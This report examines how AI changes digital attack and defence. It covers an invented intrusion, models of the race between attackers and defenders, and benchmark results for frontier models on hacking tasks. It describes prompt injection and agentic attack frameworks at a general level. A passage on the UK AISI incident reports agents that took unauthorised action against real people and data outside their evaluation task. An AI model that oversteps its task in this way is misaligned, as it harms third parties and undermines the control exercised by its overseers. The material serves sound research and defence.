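# How AI affects digital security and safety

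## How digital attacks work and where AI enters them

Digital security is the protection of computer systems against people who mean to misuse them. For most of the field's history, the supply of skilled people limited both attackers and defenders, because a person had to read the code, write the attack program and work through the victim's network by hand. AI systems now do a growing share of that work. They find flaws in software, write programs that exploit them, carry out intrusions that take many steps and imitate people convincingly. Defenders use the same abilities to find and repair flaws. Companies also build AI into the systems that need protection. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid expert review, treats AI as a tool of attack, a tool of defence and a target. Many of the hard questions arise where these roles overlap.

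### Security and safety

Digital safety differs from security. It means that computer systems don't cause harm through faults or unintended actions, which can happen without an attacker. If a thief tricks a bank customer into giving up a password and empties the account, the bank has a security problem. A software fault that disrupts banking is a safety problem. In November 2026, technical trouble at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, caused online delays at several major banks. Chase blamed a "software bug", according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

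Some engineers would treat safety and security as one property. Nancy Leveson of MIT, writing in the collection *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (2020), defines safety as freedom from losses, whatever their cause. Her example is Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges by spinning them too fast. A mechanical speed limiter protects the machine equally well against a saboteur and a programmer's mistake. In the same volume, Blokland and Reniers give a reason to keep safety and security separate. Accidents repeat themselves, so engineers can estimate their frequency from past data. That data is a less reliable guide to future attacks because attackers keep inventing new methods.

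Not all writers on AI use intent to separate safety from security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) does, placing unintentional risks under safety and deliberate threats under security. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through malfunction or malicious misuse, which puts some attacks under safety.

### One intrusion from start to finish

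MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a catalogue called ATT&CK that sorts attackers' methods under 15 goals, starting with reconnaissance and ending with "impact" (damage to systems or data). An invented case shows how the main goals fit together. Its outline, an email attachment that leads to a neglected database, comes from a scenario in *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a review of research on how organisations share information about attacks.

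Suppose a criminal group wants data to sell or hold to ransom, and does not much care whose it is. It finds a company of 300 people that makes industrial pumps. A job advert mentions the company's database software, a supplier's website lists the company as a customer, and a trade-fair page names a clerk in accounts. Gathering public information like this is called reconnaissance. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) draws attention to how automation changes reconnaissance. When software can read the adverts and supplier pages of thousands of firms, a small manufacturer no longer has to be especially valuable for attackers to target it.

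A week later the clerk receives an invoice that appears to come from the supplier. This is phishing (deception by message), a form of social engineering, in which the attacker manipulates a person instead of a machine. When the clerk opens the attachment, a script inside it downloads malware (harmful software), which contacts a server that the group controls and carries out the commands it receives. The group now has a foothold on one laptop, with the clerk's permissions.

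Attackers can also get in through a flaw in a machine that can be reached from the internet. Such flaws are now the most common way in, accounting for 31% of breaches, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). This is the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's annual study that they have overtaken stolen passwords and other credentials.

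The laptop holds little of value, so the malware scans the internal network and finds a database server with a vulnerability. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a program or method that uses a vulnerability. The definition from NIST, the US standards institute, includes weaknesses that an accident could trigger, so the same flaw can affect both security and safety. Disclosed vulnerabilities go into a public register under unique identifiers, so that different parties can be sure they are discussing the same flaw, as the CVE Program's *Terminology* explains. People in the field call each entry a CVE.

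The pump maker's flaw is CVE-2021-44228, better known as Log4Shell. It was in a widely used logging component that recorded text such as the name a visitor had typed. The component treated certain text as an instruction to fetch a program from another computer and run it, so anyone who could get that text into the log could take over the machine.

Log4Shell has had a patch, a corrected version of the software, since December 2021, but the pump maker never installed it on this server. An n-day is a vulnerability like this one, which the software's maker has disclosed and patched but which stays open wherever nobody has installed the patch. Such delays are common, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), an account of the same breach study, reports that organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a vulnerability fully, up from 32 the year before. A patch can even help attackers at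 first, since they can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. The time to protection is what matters to the defender, and it includes not only writing the fix but the whole period from the discovery of a flaw until users have installed the fix.

Administrators have reasons to hesitate, because work on security can itself cause a failure of safety. Doan and Day (2024), in *The worst IT catastrophe ever*, reported that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike had hit 8.5 million devices. In November 2026, after a run of outages at banks, airlines and technology companies, US officials blamed maintenance and technical changes and ruled out a coordinated attack. Some experts told ABC News that the evidence was too thin to confirm the causes. Former security officials nonetheless warned in DiMolfetta's *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses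 maintain critical systems* (2026) that pressure to fix flaws quickly can raise the risk of downtime.

If the group had found a flaw that the database's maker did not know about, there would have been no patch to install. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before the software's maker knows of it or has a fix, though definitions vary. NIST's *zero day attack* entry requires only that the vulnerability be "previously unknown" and does not specify to whom. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, lists three common meanings of a zero-day attack: one that comes before the maker knows of the flaw, before a fix exists, or before the public knows of the flaw. Two counts of zero-days can therefore differ simply because they use different definitions.

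At the pump maker, the exploit gives the group control of the database server. There it finds an administrator's password, which gives it wider permissions (privilege escalation) and lets it move from machine to machine (lateral movement). It collects customer records and designs, and sends several gigabytes out over an encrypted connection (exfiltration). The group may then encrypt the company's files and demand payment, which makes the intrusion a ransomware attack.

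Security people often say, as do the National Academies, that an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender must protect everything. This is most true of breaking in. Once inside, the group had to complete several steps in a row, and a working alarm, a separate network for the database or an installed patch could have stopped it at any of them.

### Models, agents and harnesses

Most of the AI systems relevant here are large language models, programs that developers train on large amounts of text and code to generate more of both on request. A model on its own can explain Log4Shell or draft the false invoice, but it cannot access the pump maker's network. An AI agent can, because it is a model that pursues a goal by running tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. An agent depends on a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

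The harness first sends the model a goal and a description of the tools. The model outputs a command, such as a network scan. The harness runs the command and returns the output, in this case a list of machines and the services on them. The model picks a machine and issues another command, and the cycle repeats until the model reaches the goal or runs out of time or money. On long tasks the harness also stores notes, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once.

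The same model can perform very differently in different harnesses (also called "scaffolding"). Bengio and colleagues mention reports that outside groups used scaffolding to get stronger hacking performance from certain models than tests before release had measured. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the US consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, therefore treats the full combination of model, harness, tools and autonomy as the unit of risk. An agentic offensive framework is attack software that combines these parts so that AI agents can plan and carry out the steps of an intrusion.

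Who runs the model also matters. A company that serves a model from its own computers can look for signs of misuse and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that are set in training and determine its behaviour, so anyone can download, run and alter it. An attacker can run the model offline, where the developer can't monitor it, and remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Defenders also benefit from open-weight models. A hospital, for example, can use one to check its software without sending the code to an outside firm.

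### Which advances help which steps

AI has mostly made existing steps in an attack cheaper, faster or more convincing, much as a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI forecast. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026), which covers the computers that run factories and utilities, finds that AI amplifies old attack behaviours and identifies no new category of attack. One of these behaviours is chaining small weaknesses. A reused password, an exposed remote-access device, a misconfigured firewall rule and an insecure protocol may each be tolerable alone but together form a path into the plant. AI tools help attackers find such paths faster and with less skill.

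AI helps more with some steps of an attack than with others. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) graded the evidence for seven steps on four levels, from no demonstrated effect to large-scale use. They found that AI was already being used at large scale to deceive people, while most AI-driven attacks on software were still research demonstrations. They left out cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption and digital signatures, because they judged it beyond AI's abilities at the time. Results from 2026 have overturned that judgement, and agents have also improved a great deal since the paper was published.

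Deception came first because it requires little more than plausible language and some facts about the victim. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) borrows a three-part scheme from Schmitt and Flechais, covering realistic text, voice and video; targeting with personal data; and campaigns that adapt automatically to replies. Convincing details matter more than polished grammar. A message to an engineer that names a plausible firmware version and maintenance task avoids suspicion far more reliably than generic phishing. Verizon found that fake text messages and calls succeed 40% more often than email phishing. That figure covers deception with or without AI, but it explains why attackers would want an inexpensive way to imitate a voice.

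Reinforcement learning is a training method especially relevant to digital attacks. A model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure marks each attempt, and training makes the successful patterns more likely. The method scales best when a computer can do the marking, and hacking offers many such tasks, since a computer can check whether a program crashed or whether an agent reached a protected file. Agents then use these skills in environments that nobody described in advance. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agents in attack and defence, contrasts older reconnaissance tools, which follow fixed rules, with agents, which can change strategy according to what they find.

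| Advance in AI | Attack steps it helps | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about code | Finding vulnerabilities; writing exploits; turning a patch into an attack on unpatched machines | Finding a flaw means working out what a program does with input its author did not expect. A model can do this across far more code than a person has time to read. |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can score | Writing exploits; privilege escalation | An exploit works or fails, and a program can check which. Developers can therefore train a model on very large numbers of attempts without a human judge. |
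| Long-running agents | Exploring the network; lateral movement; theft of data | After entry, each step depends on the result of the one before. An agent that keeps track of its goal and findings for hours can continue without an operator. |
| Many agents in parallel | Reconnaissance; searching for vulnerabilities; campaigns against many targets | Each copy of a model can take a different file, machine or company. One success may be enough for the attacker. |
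| Language generation | Profiling victims; phishing; extortion messages | A model writes fluently in many languages and can work in details from public pages. A message for one particular clerk then costs little more than a generic one. |
| Voice and video synthesis | Impersonation by phone or video call, for example to obtain a password reset | People accept a familiar voice or face as proof of identity. |
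| Mathematical reasoning applied to cryptography | Reading encrypted data; forging digital signatures | Cryptographic schemes rely on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A faster method weakens every system that uses the scheme, even if its code has no mistakes. |

Defenders can use most of these abilities too, especially the first two, but the National Academies expect attackers to gain more in the near term. AI reduces the steps and time needed to find a flaw, write an exploit and draft a lure. It does less to speed up checking alerts, coordinating teams and installing patches on working systems, for the reasons that the outages of 2024 and 2026 illustrate.

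### New hazards in engineered systems

A company that adds AI to its products and office systems also adds ways for them to fail. Generative models come with no firm guarantees about how they will behave, and the National Academies observe that even expert users cannot always predict their output. Someone using a chatbot may notice a wrong answer, but when an agent makes an error or is manipulated from outside, the effects can carry into every later step of an automated process.

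| Hazard | How harm comes about | Security or safety |
|---|---|---|
| Models that outsiders can manipulate | A model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. Someone who plants text in a web page or email may get the model to follow it as an instruction (prompt injection), much as Log4Shell turned logged text into commands. | Security |
| Insecure generated code | A model can write code that does its job and still contains a vulnerability. A developer who accepts it without close review passes the flaw on to every user. | Safety if the code fails by itself; security if an attacker finds the flaw |
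| Agents with too much permission | An agent with the power to delete files, spend money or send messages can do so by mistake. Every added permission widens the harm that one wrong step can do. | Safety; also security if an attacker steers the agent |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered the last of these hazards in its own work. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking evaluation in July 2026. Staff noticed unusual transfers of data out of the institute's research systems. The agents had access to the open internet, and the testers had switched off some safety filters to see what the models could do. Those conditions are more permissive than ordinary use, so the incident is poor evidence of how often agents misbehave. It does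 show that an agent can do harm outside its task when nothing in its environment prevents it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical models of attack and defence start from assumptions about quantities such as the cost of finding a flaw or the speed of patching, and show who gains when AI changes those quantities. They help identify which quantities matter, but the actual values have to come from observation.

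Tests of AI systems supply some of those values. They range from short hacking puzzles to cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising or testing attacks. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), for example, tests whether an agent can exploit a single flaw and also link steps across several machines. Success shows that a system has the ability under the test's conditions. Bengio and colleagues explain that scores can be too high if the training data happened to contain the test, or too low if the testers failed to draw out what the model can do. Experiments with human participants measure uplift, which is how much better a person performs with an AI system than without it. Random assignment lets researchers attribute the difference to the AI, but only for the people, tasks and model in the experiment.

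Searches for flaws in real software and cryptography avoid the artificiality of set tasks, because a software maker or another researcher can confirm that a flaw is real. They don't show how many flaws were missed or whether a criminal group could have repeated the search. Statistics on disclosed and exploited flaws are much broader, but they reflect many causes. The number of flaws in the CVE register may rise because programmers make more mistakes, more people look for them or the register becomes more complete. Verizon's 2026 study also covers incidents only up to October 2025, so it predates the latest models.

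A well-documented case proves that someone used AI in a real attack, and sometimes shows which steps they used it for. Such accounts come mainly from incident reports and security companies' intelligence, which seldom make clear whether AI caused a trend or merely accompanied it. Evidence about the dangers of AI systems themselves has similar limits. Staged attacks on these systems show what is possible, and accident records show what has happened, but the records usually don't count the occasions when nothing went wrong.

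Surveys and forecasts record what informed people expect. They are useful where data are missing, but can be checked only later. In defensive research, trials of automated repair measure how often a patch fixes the flaw without breaking the program. Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property. It can rule out whole classes of flaws, but only those covered by the properties its users thought to state. Studies of restricted access and faster patching examine how much time these measures gain, and for whom.

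## What models of attack and defence predict

Scholars of conflict use the term offence-defence balance for the relative ease of attacking and defending. Digital security has no single balance, since a bank with a large security staff can defend itself against the same criminals much more easily than a pump maker with an unpatched server. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that whether and how AI shifts the advantage matters more than which side has it. In simple models, giving both sides better tools often does shift it, because defenders have to do more than find flaws.

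### A race to find one flaw

This subsection uses a model made for this report, and its numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose a program contains a flaw that nobody has found. Attackers find it at a rate of *a* per year and defenders at a rate of *d* per year. A rate of 0.20 means an average wait of five years. After the defenders find the flaw, users stay exposed for a period *L*, the time to protection. The attackers win if they find the flaw before that period ends.

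For users to escape, the defenders must find the flaw first, which happens with probability d/(a+d). The attackers must then fail to find it during the time to protection, which happens with probability e^(−aL), where e is about 2.718. Multiplying the two gives the chance that users escape, so the attackers' chance is:

**1 − [d/(a+d)] · e^(−aL)**

| Case | a (per year) | d (per year) | L (years) | Chance that attackers have the flaw before users are safe |
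|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 21% |
| Both sides find flaws ten times faster | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 29% |
| Both sides ten times faster, and protection too | 0.5 | 2 | 0.025 | 21% |
| Only defenders ten times faster | 0.05 | 2 | 0.25 | 4% |
| Only attackers ten times faster | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 75% |

At the starting speeds, 20 of the 21 percentage points come from cases where attackers find the flaw before defenders do. The three-month wait for protection adds only one point, because attackers who need 20 years on average seldom find the flaw in any given three months. When both sides become ten times faster, defenders still find the flaw first four times out of five, but the same wait adds more than nine points. If both sides became a hundred times faster, the attackers' chance of finding the flaw before users are protected would reach 77%. Equal progress in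 finding flaws therefore hurts users unless protection speeds up in proportion.

The model simplifies by counting a flaw as a win for the attackers even if they never write an exploit, and by assuming that the two sides search independently. Its most serious simplification is that attackers find flaws at the same rate after the defenders publish a patch. In reality, attackers can learn from the patch where to look. Murphy and Stone (2025) report in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that one of them used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working only from the public descriptions and the record of changes to the code. A patch can also point to similar flaws nearby. In 2025 Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software, and within days Chinese state hackers were attacking through a similar flaw that was still unpatched.

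Suppose the model is changed slightly so that the patch comes out halfway through the three months, and attackers who study it need one month on average to work out the flaw. For a user who installs the patch at the end of the three months, the attackers' chance rises from 21% to about 82%. For a user who installs it on the day of release, the chance is just over 20%.

### More effort on both sides

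Attackers and defenders both search a program for many flaws at once. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled this contest. In their model, a program has N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D, each at random. A flaw is useful to attackers only if defenders have missed it, so the expected number of useful flaws is A × (N − D)/N.

If attackers and defenders put equal effort into searching a program with ten flaws and each side finds one, the attackers can expect to hold 0.9 useful flaws, meaning flaws the defenders haven't repaired. This number rises to 1.6 when each side finds two and peaks at 2.5 when each finds five. It then falls to 1.6 when each finds eight and to zero when each finds all ten. While both sides have found few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so extra effort mostly gives the attackers flaws that the defenders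 don't know about. Once both sides have found most of the flaws, the defenders have already repaired most of what the attackers find.

Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they find it in ground warfare too. An attacker can concentrate on the gap in a half-built wall, so a complete wall is far more than twice as useful as half of one. They measure effort by the number of flaws a side can find, so a better tool has the same effect as a larger budget. Progress in AI could therefore help attackers for some years and then help defenders, even if the nature of the contest stays the same.

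The result depends on three assumptions: nobody adds new flaws during the period, each side's finds grow in proportion to its effort, and the contest takes place in a single round. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern still holds if effort brings diminishing returns or the two sides tend to find the same flaws. They expected it to hold over several rounds as well, but had not explored that in depth.

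Their model also counts a flaw as harmless once both sides have found it, whoever found it first. It therefore ignores the time to protection and any use attackers made of the flaw before defenders found it. This is why their curve falls to zero, while in the race model attackers still reach one flaw in five first, however fast everyone searches. The two results are compatible, because a program can end up with almost no flaws left to find after a period in which attackers used many of them.

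### Whether flaws can run out

The half of the curve that favours defenders requires them to find most of the flaws in a program. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted that they were close to doing so. If searching used up the supply of flaws, those in a given program should become harder to find over the years, but Rescorla's data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. Rescorla also argued that attackers were unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender had found, in which case fixing it would do little to hinder them.

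Duplicate discovery offers a way to test this. If attackers and defenders search the same program at random, the share of the attackers' flaws that defenders have also found indicates what share of all the flaws defenders have found. For example, defenders who know of half the flaws will, on average, know of half the flaws that attackers find.

Two studies measured how often different people find the same software flaw. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, had rare access to the records of a private group that found flaws and wrote exploits for them. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted repeat reports of the same flaw to the makers of four widely used pieces of software.

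| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | More than 200 zero-day exploits and the flaws behind them, 2002–2016 | 2,679 reported flaws, mostly serious, 2009–2017 |
| What counts as a duplicate | An outsider finds the flaw and makes it public | A second, independent party reports the flaw |
| Overlap | 0.87% in 90 days; 5.7% in a year; 40% over 14 years | 12.7% overall: OpenSSL 3.5%, Chrome 10.8%, Firefox 14.0%, Android 21.9% |

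The first version of the Herr study gave a higher figure, which Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* reported as 15% to 20% within a year. Herr and colleagues then removed some of the Chrome duplicates after discovering that they came from Google's own automated testing system or from one person reporting twice.

The two studies get different results partly because they measure different things. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who write exploits for private use look for different flaws and use different methods than people who report flaws to software makers. Herr and colleagues probably missed some duplicates, since few people bother to report a flaw once a patch is out. Neither study could count cases in which a rival found a flaw and kept it secret, which matter most to a potential victim. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, on the US government's process for deciding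 which flaws to disclose, points out that the RAND dataset is small and may not be typical.

Even so, both studies suggest that in 2017 defenders were on the part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve where more effort on both sides helps attackers. An overlap of 6% or even 22% is well short of the halfway point, after which more effort helps defenders. The comparison is rough because real searches aren't random. Several finders often discover the same easy flaws, which makes coverage look better than it is, while differences in method make it look worse.

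Low overlap also has two possible explanations, as Ablon and Bogart note. Flaws may be so plentiful that two searchers seldom find the same one, in which case an attacker who loses one can find another. Or they may be so hard to find that few people succeed, in which case an attacker will struggle to replace a flaw that is repaired. The data don't show which explanation is right. The supply of flaws also changes because, as Murphy and Stone point out, companies keep adding features and even a repair can introduce a new flaw.

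AI could change how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that highly optimised tools might overlap more in what they find than people do, which would favour defenders. If many parties now run similar models on the same code, secret flaws should lose their value sooner than the 6.9 years that exploits in the RAND data lasted on average. But more overlap also makes slow patching more dangerous, because an attacker with a similar model may soon find the same flaw as a defender. Even before modern AI, more than 60% of repeat discoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, although this is partly because people stopped reporting flaws after a patch.

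### Why attackers may gain first

The National Academies expect attackers to gain first because AI speeds up finding and exploiting flaws more than it speeds up installing patches. This matches the case in the race model where both rates of discovery rise, the time to protection hardly changes, and the attackers' chance increases from 21% to 29%.

Writing patches faster would help less than one might expect. Murphy and Stone cite Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, which says that makers fixed 96.9% of the flaws it reported within its deadline of 90 days plus a possible extension. Many attacks succeed long after that, against organisations that have not installed the fix. Guo and colleagues, whose review covered work up to August 2025, found no measurable effect of AI on developing or deploying fixes. Development is more likely than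 deployment to have changed since then.

The same difference affects how developers train models. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the US think tank Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) notes that hacking is well suited to reinforcement learning because it can be scored automatically. A computer can partly score a repair too, by checking that the exploit no longer works and that the program still passes its tests. It can't so easily check whether a hospital's booking system that depends on the program in undocumented ways will still work after the repair.

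Withers adds that cost can favour attackers, because the best results increasingly come from letting a model run for a long time, which is expensive. Suppose a thorough search costs $1,000 for each component of a system. A company with 5,000 components would have to spend $5 million to check them all, while an attacker with $50,000 could search 50 of them and might need only one flaw. The argument is strongest for systems that a company built for itself, and weaker for shared software, because the maker can pay for one search that protects every customer.

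Withers also thinks unreliable AI is a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. A criminal whose agent crashes a victim's server loses one target among many, but a defender whose agent does the same causes an outage. Cyberattacks played a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, partly because sophisticated operations take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour. Withers expects fully autonomous attacks to remove this limit on states.

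AI may also change whom attackers choose, by making less valuable victims profitable to attack. An attack makes financial sense when the chance of success multiplied by the likely gain exceeds the cost. If an attempt takes $5,000 of skilled labour and works one time in twenty, the victim must be worth more than $100,000. If an agent can make the same attempt for $20, the victim must be worth more than $400, or more than $4,000 if the agent succeeds only one time in 200.

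*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) develops this reasoning from a 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues. Writing an exploit costs about the same whether a program has a thousand users or a hundred million, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. If agents make exploits cheap, obscure programs and neglected devices become worth attacking. Agents can also tailor the attack to each victim after breaking in. Ransomware groups have usually treated all victims alike because studying each one took too long, but an agent can read a company's documents and work out what it would pay most to protect. Zhuo and colleagues assume an attacker who wants the largest total profit and doesn't mind failing often. A spy service that must get into one particular ministry gains less from cheap attempts that mostly fail.

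The number of attackers may also grow. Nadya Bliss, who co-wrote the National Academies' review, says in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026) that launching a sophisticated attack used to require a sophisticated attacker. Murphy and Stone expect AI to weaken deterrence too, because investigators identify culprits partly by their habits, such as reused code and working hours, and an AI agent need not share its operator's habits.

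Murphy and Stone are mainly concerned about what they call trailing-edge organisations, which run old systems, have few security staff and install patches late. These are common. In a UK government survey published in 2025, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Many such firms have escaped serious harm because skilled criminals were scarce and had better targets. Not improving security could even be a reasonable business decision, since much of the harm from a breach falls on customers.

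Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, shows why money and warnings may not be enough to protect a company. On March 6, 2017, the makers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw in it. Equifax circulated the warning and patched its systems within days, but missed one old application. Attackers broke in through it on May 13 and stole records on about 148 million Americans. The company took 76 days to notice. An internal audit years earlier had recommended automated patching and a proper inventory of systems, but Equifax had finished neither. The attack needed no AI, but it is evidence of how slowly a large company can change. Murphy and Stone expect that if attacks on such companies rise quickly, many of the companies will start hiring at the same time, from a pool of security staff that is already too small.

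### What defenders can do that attackers can't

Defenders can see their own systems, while attackers have to discover them. The pump maker can give an AI system its source code, its network records and a list of its machines. The National Academies think this could become a structural advantage in the long run if defenders use AI to test, monitor and repair their systems continuously instead of in occasional audits. Murphy and Stone partly agree. They say an automatic inventory could have found Equifax's forgotten application, and they expect defenders eventually to gain a decisive advantage in spotting intruders on their own networks. But every company's network is different, so each must pay to fit the new tools to its own systems.

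Software makers have a further advantage because they can search code before anyone else has it. Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and had it fixed before the faulty version reached users. In the race model, the attackers' rate is zero until release, so they can't exploit a flaw that the maker finds by then. This advantage helps less with the large amount of old code already in use. Murphy and Stone wrote in 2025 that AI was much better at writing new code than at reworking old code. The value of the advantage depends heavily on how much that has changed.

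Defenders can also get new models before attackers if developers release them in stages. The race model gives a rough estimate of how much this head start might help with flaws that already exist. If defenders become ten times faster immediately and attackers do so three months later, a delay equal to the time to protection, the attackers' chance is 21%, the same as before either side improved. A six-month delay reduces it to about 14%, and a one-year delay to about 7%. These figures assume that defenders make full use of the delay and that attackers have no other source of equally good models. The National Academies doubt that such restrictions can last, partly because of open-weight models.

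The expert survey by Guo and colleagues fits the idea of a temporary advantage for attackers. Respondents expected AI to tilt the balance towards attackers by 31.7% within two years, 12.8% within five and 0.46% within ten. The survey can't support this much precision, since only 34 people completed it and the researchers recruited them through professional contacts.

The best reason to expect the balance to shift toward defenders is that a repair can be permanent. Once a flaw is repaired, an attacker must find another, while the maker's single repair protects everyone who installs it, including firms that could never have found the flaw. But some users get a repair late or not at all. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. Makers of web servers and browsers could fix it quickly. Owners of industrial controllers and network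 equipment that contained the same code had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to build and test an update, and they never got one if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

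## Tests of AI systems on hacking tasks

The race model depends on how fast attackers find and exploit flaws. Tests of AI systems don't measure that speed directly, but they show which tasks an agent can complete, what an attempt costs and how quickly both are changing. By autumn 2026, many of the older tests had become too easy for the strongest models. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the model achieved the maximum score on a demanding test of exploit writing. In December, the UK institute AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, attacks simulated corporate networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, to which Anthropic restricts access.

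### How the tests work

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, on a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model has to break in to read it. Scoring is simple because the model either submits the right text or doesn't. Each exercise isolates a skill, such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes its set of 96 short tasks of this sort, at four levels of difficulty. A data analyst with little security knowledge might manage the easiest, while the hardest usually require at least ten years' experience. AISI gives a model several attempts at each task and reports the average success rate.

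In an exploit test, the tester gives the model a program with a known flaw, often with the patch, and the model has to write a working attack. The model doesn't have to find the flaw, so these tests are better evidence of how well it can exploit n-days (publicly known flaws) than zero-days (flaws the developer doesn't yet know about).

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A program checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code and making it crash, to reading and changing memory, to running any code the attacker chooses. Models earn partial credit for getting partway. ExploitGym, a larger test with 869 flaws, gives no credit unless the model runs code on the target and retrieves a flag. A second AI system then checks that the exploit used the intended flaw.

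In a cyber range, the model has to carry out many linked steps. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has 32 steps to complete, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI measures the average number of steps completed and how many attempts complete all 32.

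PACEbench, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, also tests whole attacks. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) expanded it to 32 environments to test whether a model can go from analysing a vulnerability to building a working exploit without help. They argue that such a test should also examine how a model adapts to defences. In their separate capture-the-flag exercises, models available in January 2026 solved easy and medium puzzles but failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. The models often succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they rarely recovered from an error. Later models have largely overcome these weaknesses.

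### Results for the newest models

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and its parameters in November. AISI tested the model on three new ranges with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5, which dates from June, completed the hardest range. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. At that price, even quite small firms could be worth attacking, although a real attacker would also have to pay to get into the network.

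OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive abilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | Reach a set goal in current products, with no planted flaw | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out a multi-stage attack | 27% | 59% |
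| Atomic Challenges: exploitation | Find and exploit flaws in short tasks | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges: networks | Attack a simulated network in short tasks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges: evasion | Avoid detection in short tasks | 51% | 52% |

Astra improved most over its predecessor where there was the most room to improve, except at evasion. Both models failed at evasion about half the time, and Astra was hardly better. This is weak evidence because the Atomic suite has only 22 challenges, but evasion is the ability an attacker needs most against a company with working alarms.

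Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target (one with its normal protections in place and properly set up). OpenAI nonetheless rated Astra "Critical" on its risk scale, partly because the model had broken into a hardened browser and operating system in the company's laboratory. Different test conditions may explain the different results. OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 sub-agents, and the browser attack took 41 hours of work in total. There is also no agreed definition of "hardened".

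Anthropic's models improved over the same period. The company's system card reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is at least as good as Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal hacking tests, and much better than Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

### The jump in spring 2026

These results follow a large improvement in April 2026. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level exercises. A year earlier, no model had solved any. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which centres on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability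 to attack industrial equipment.

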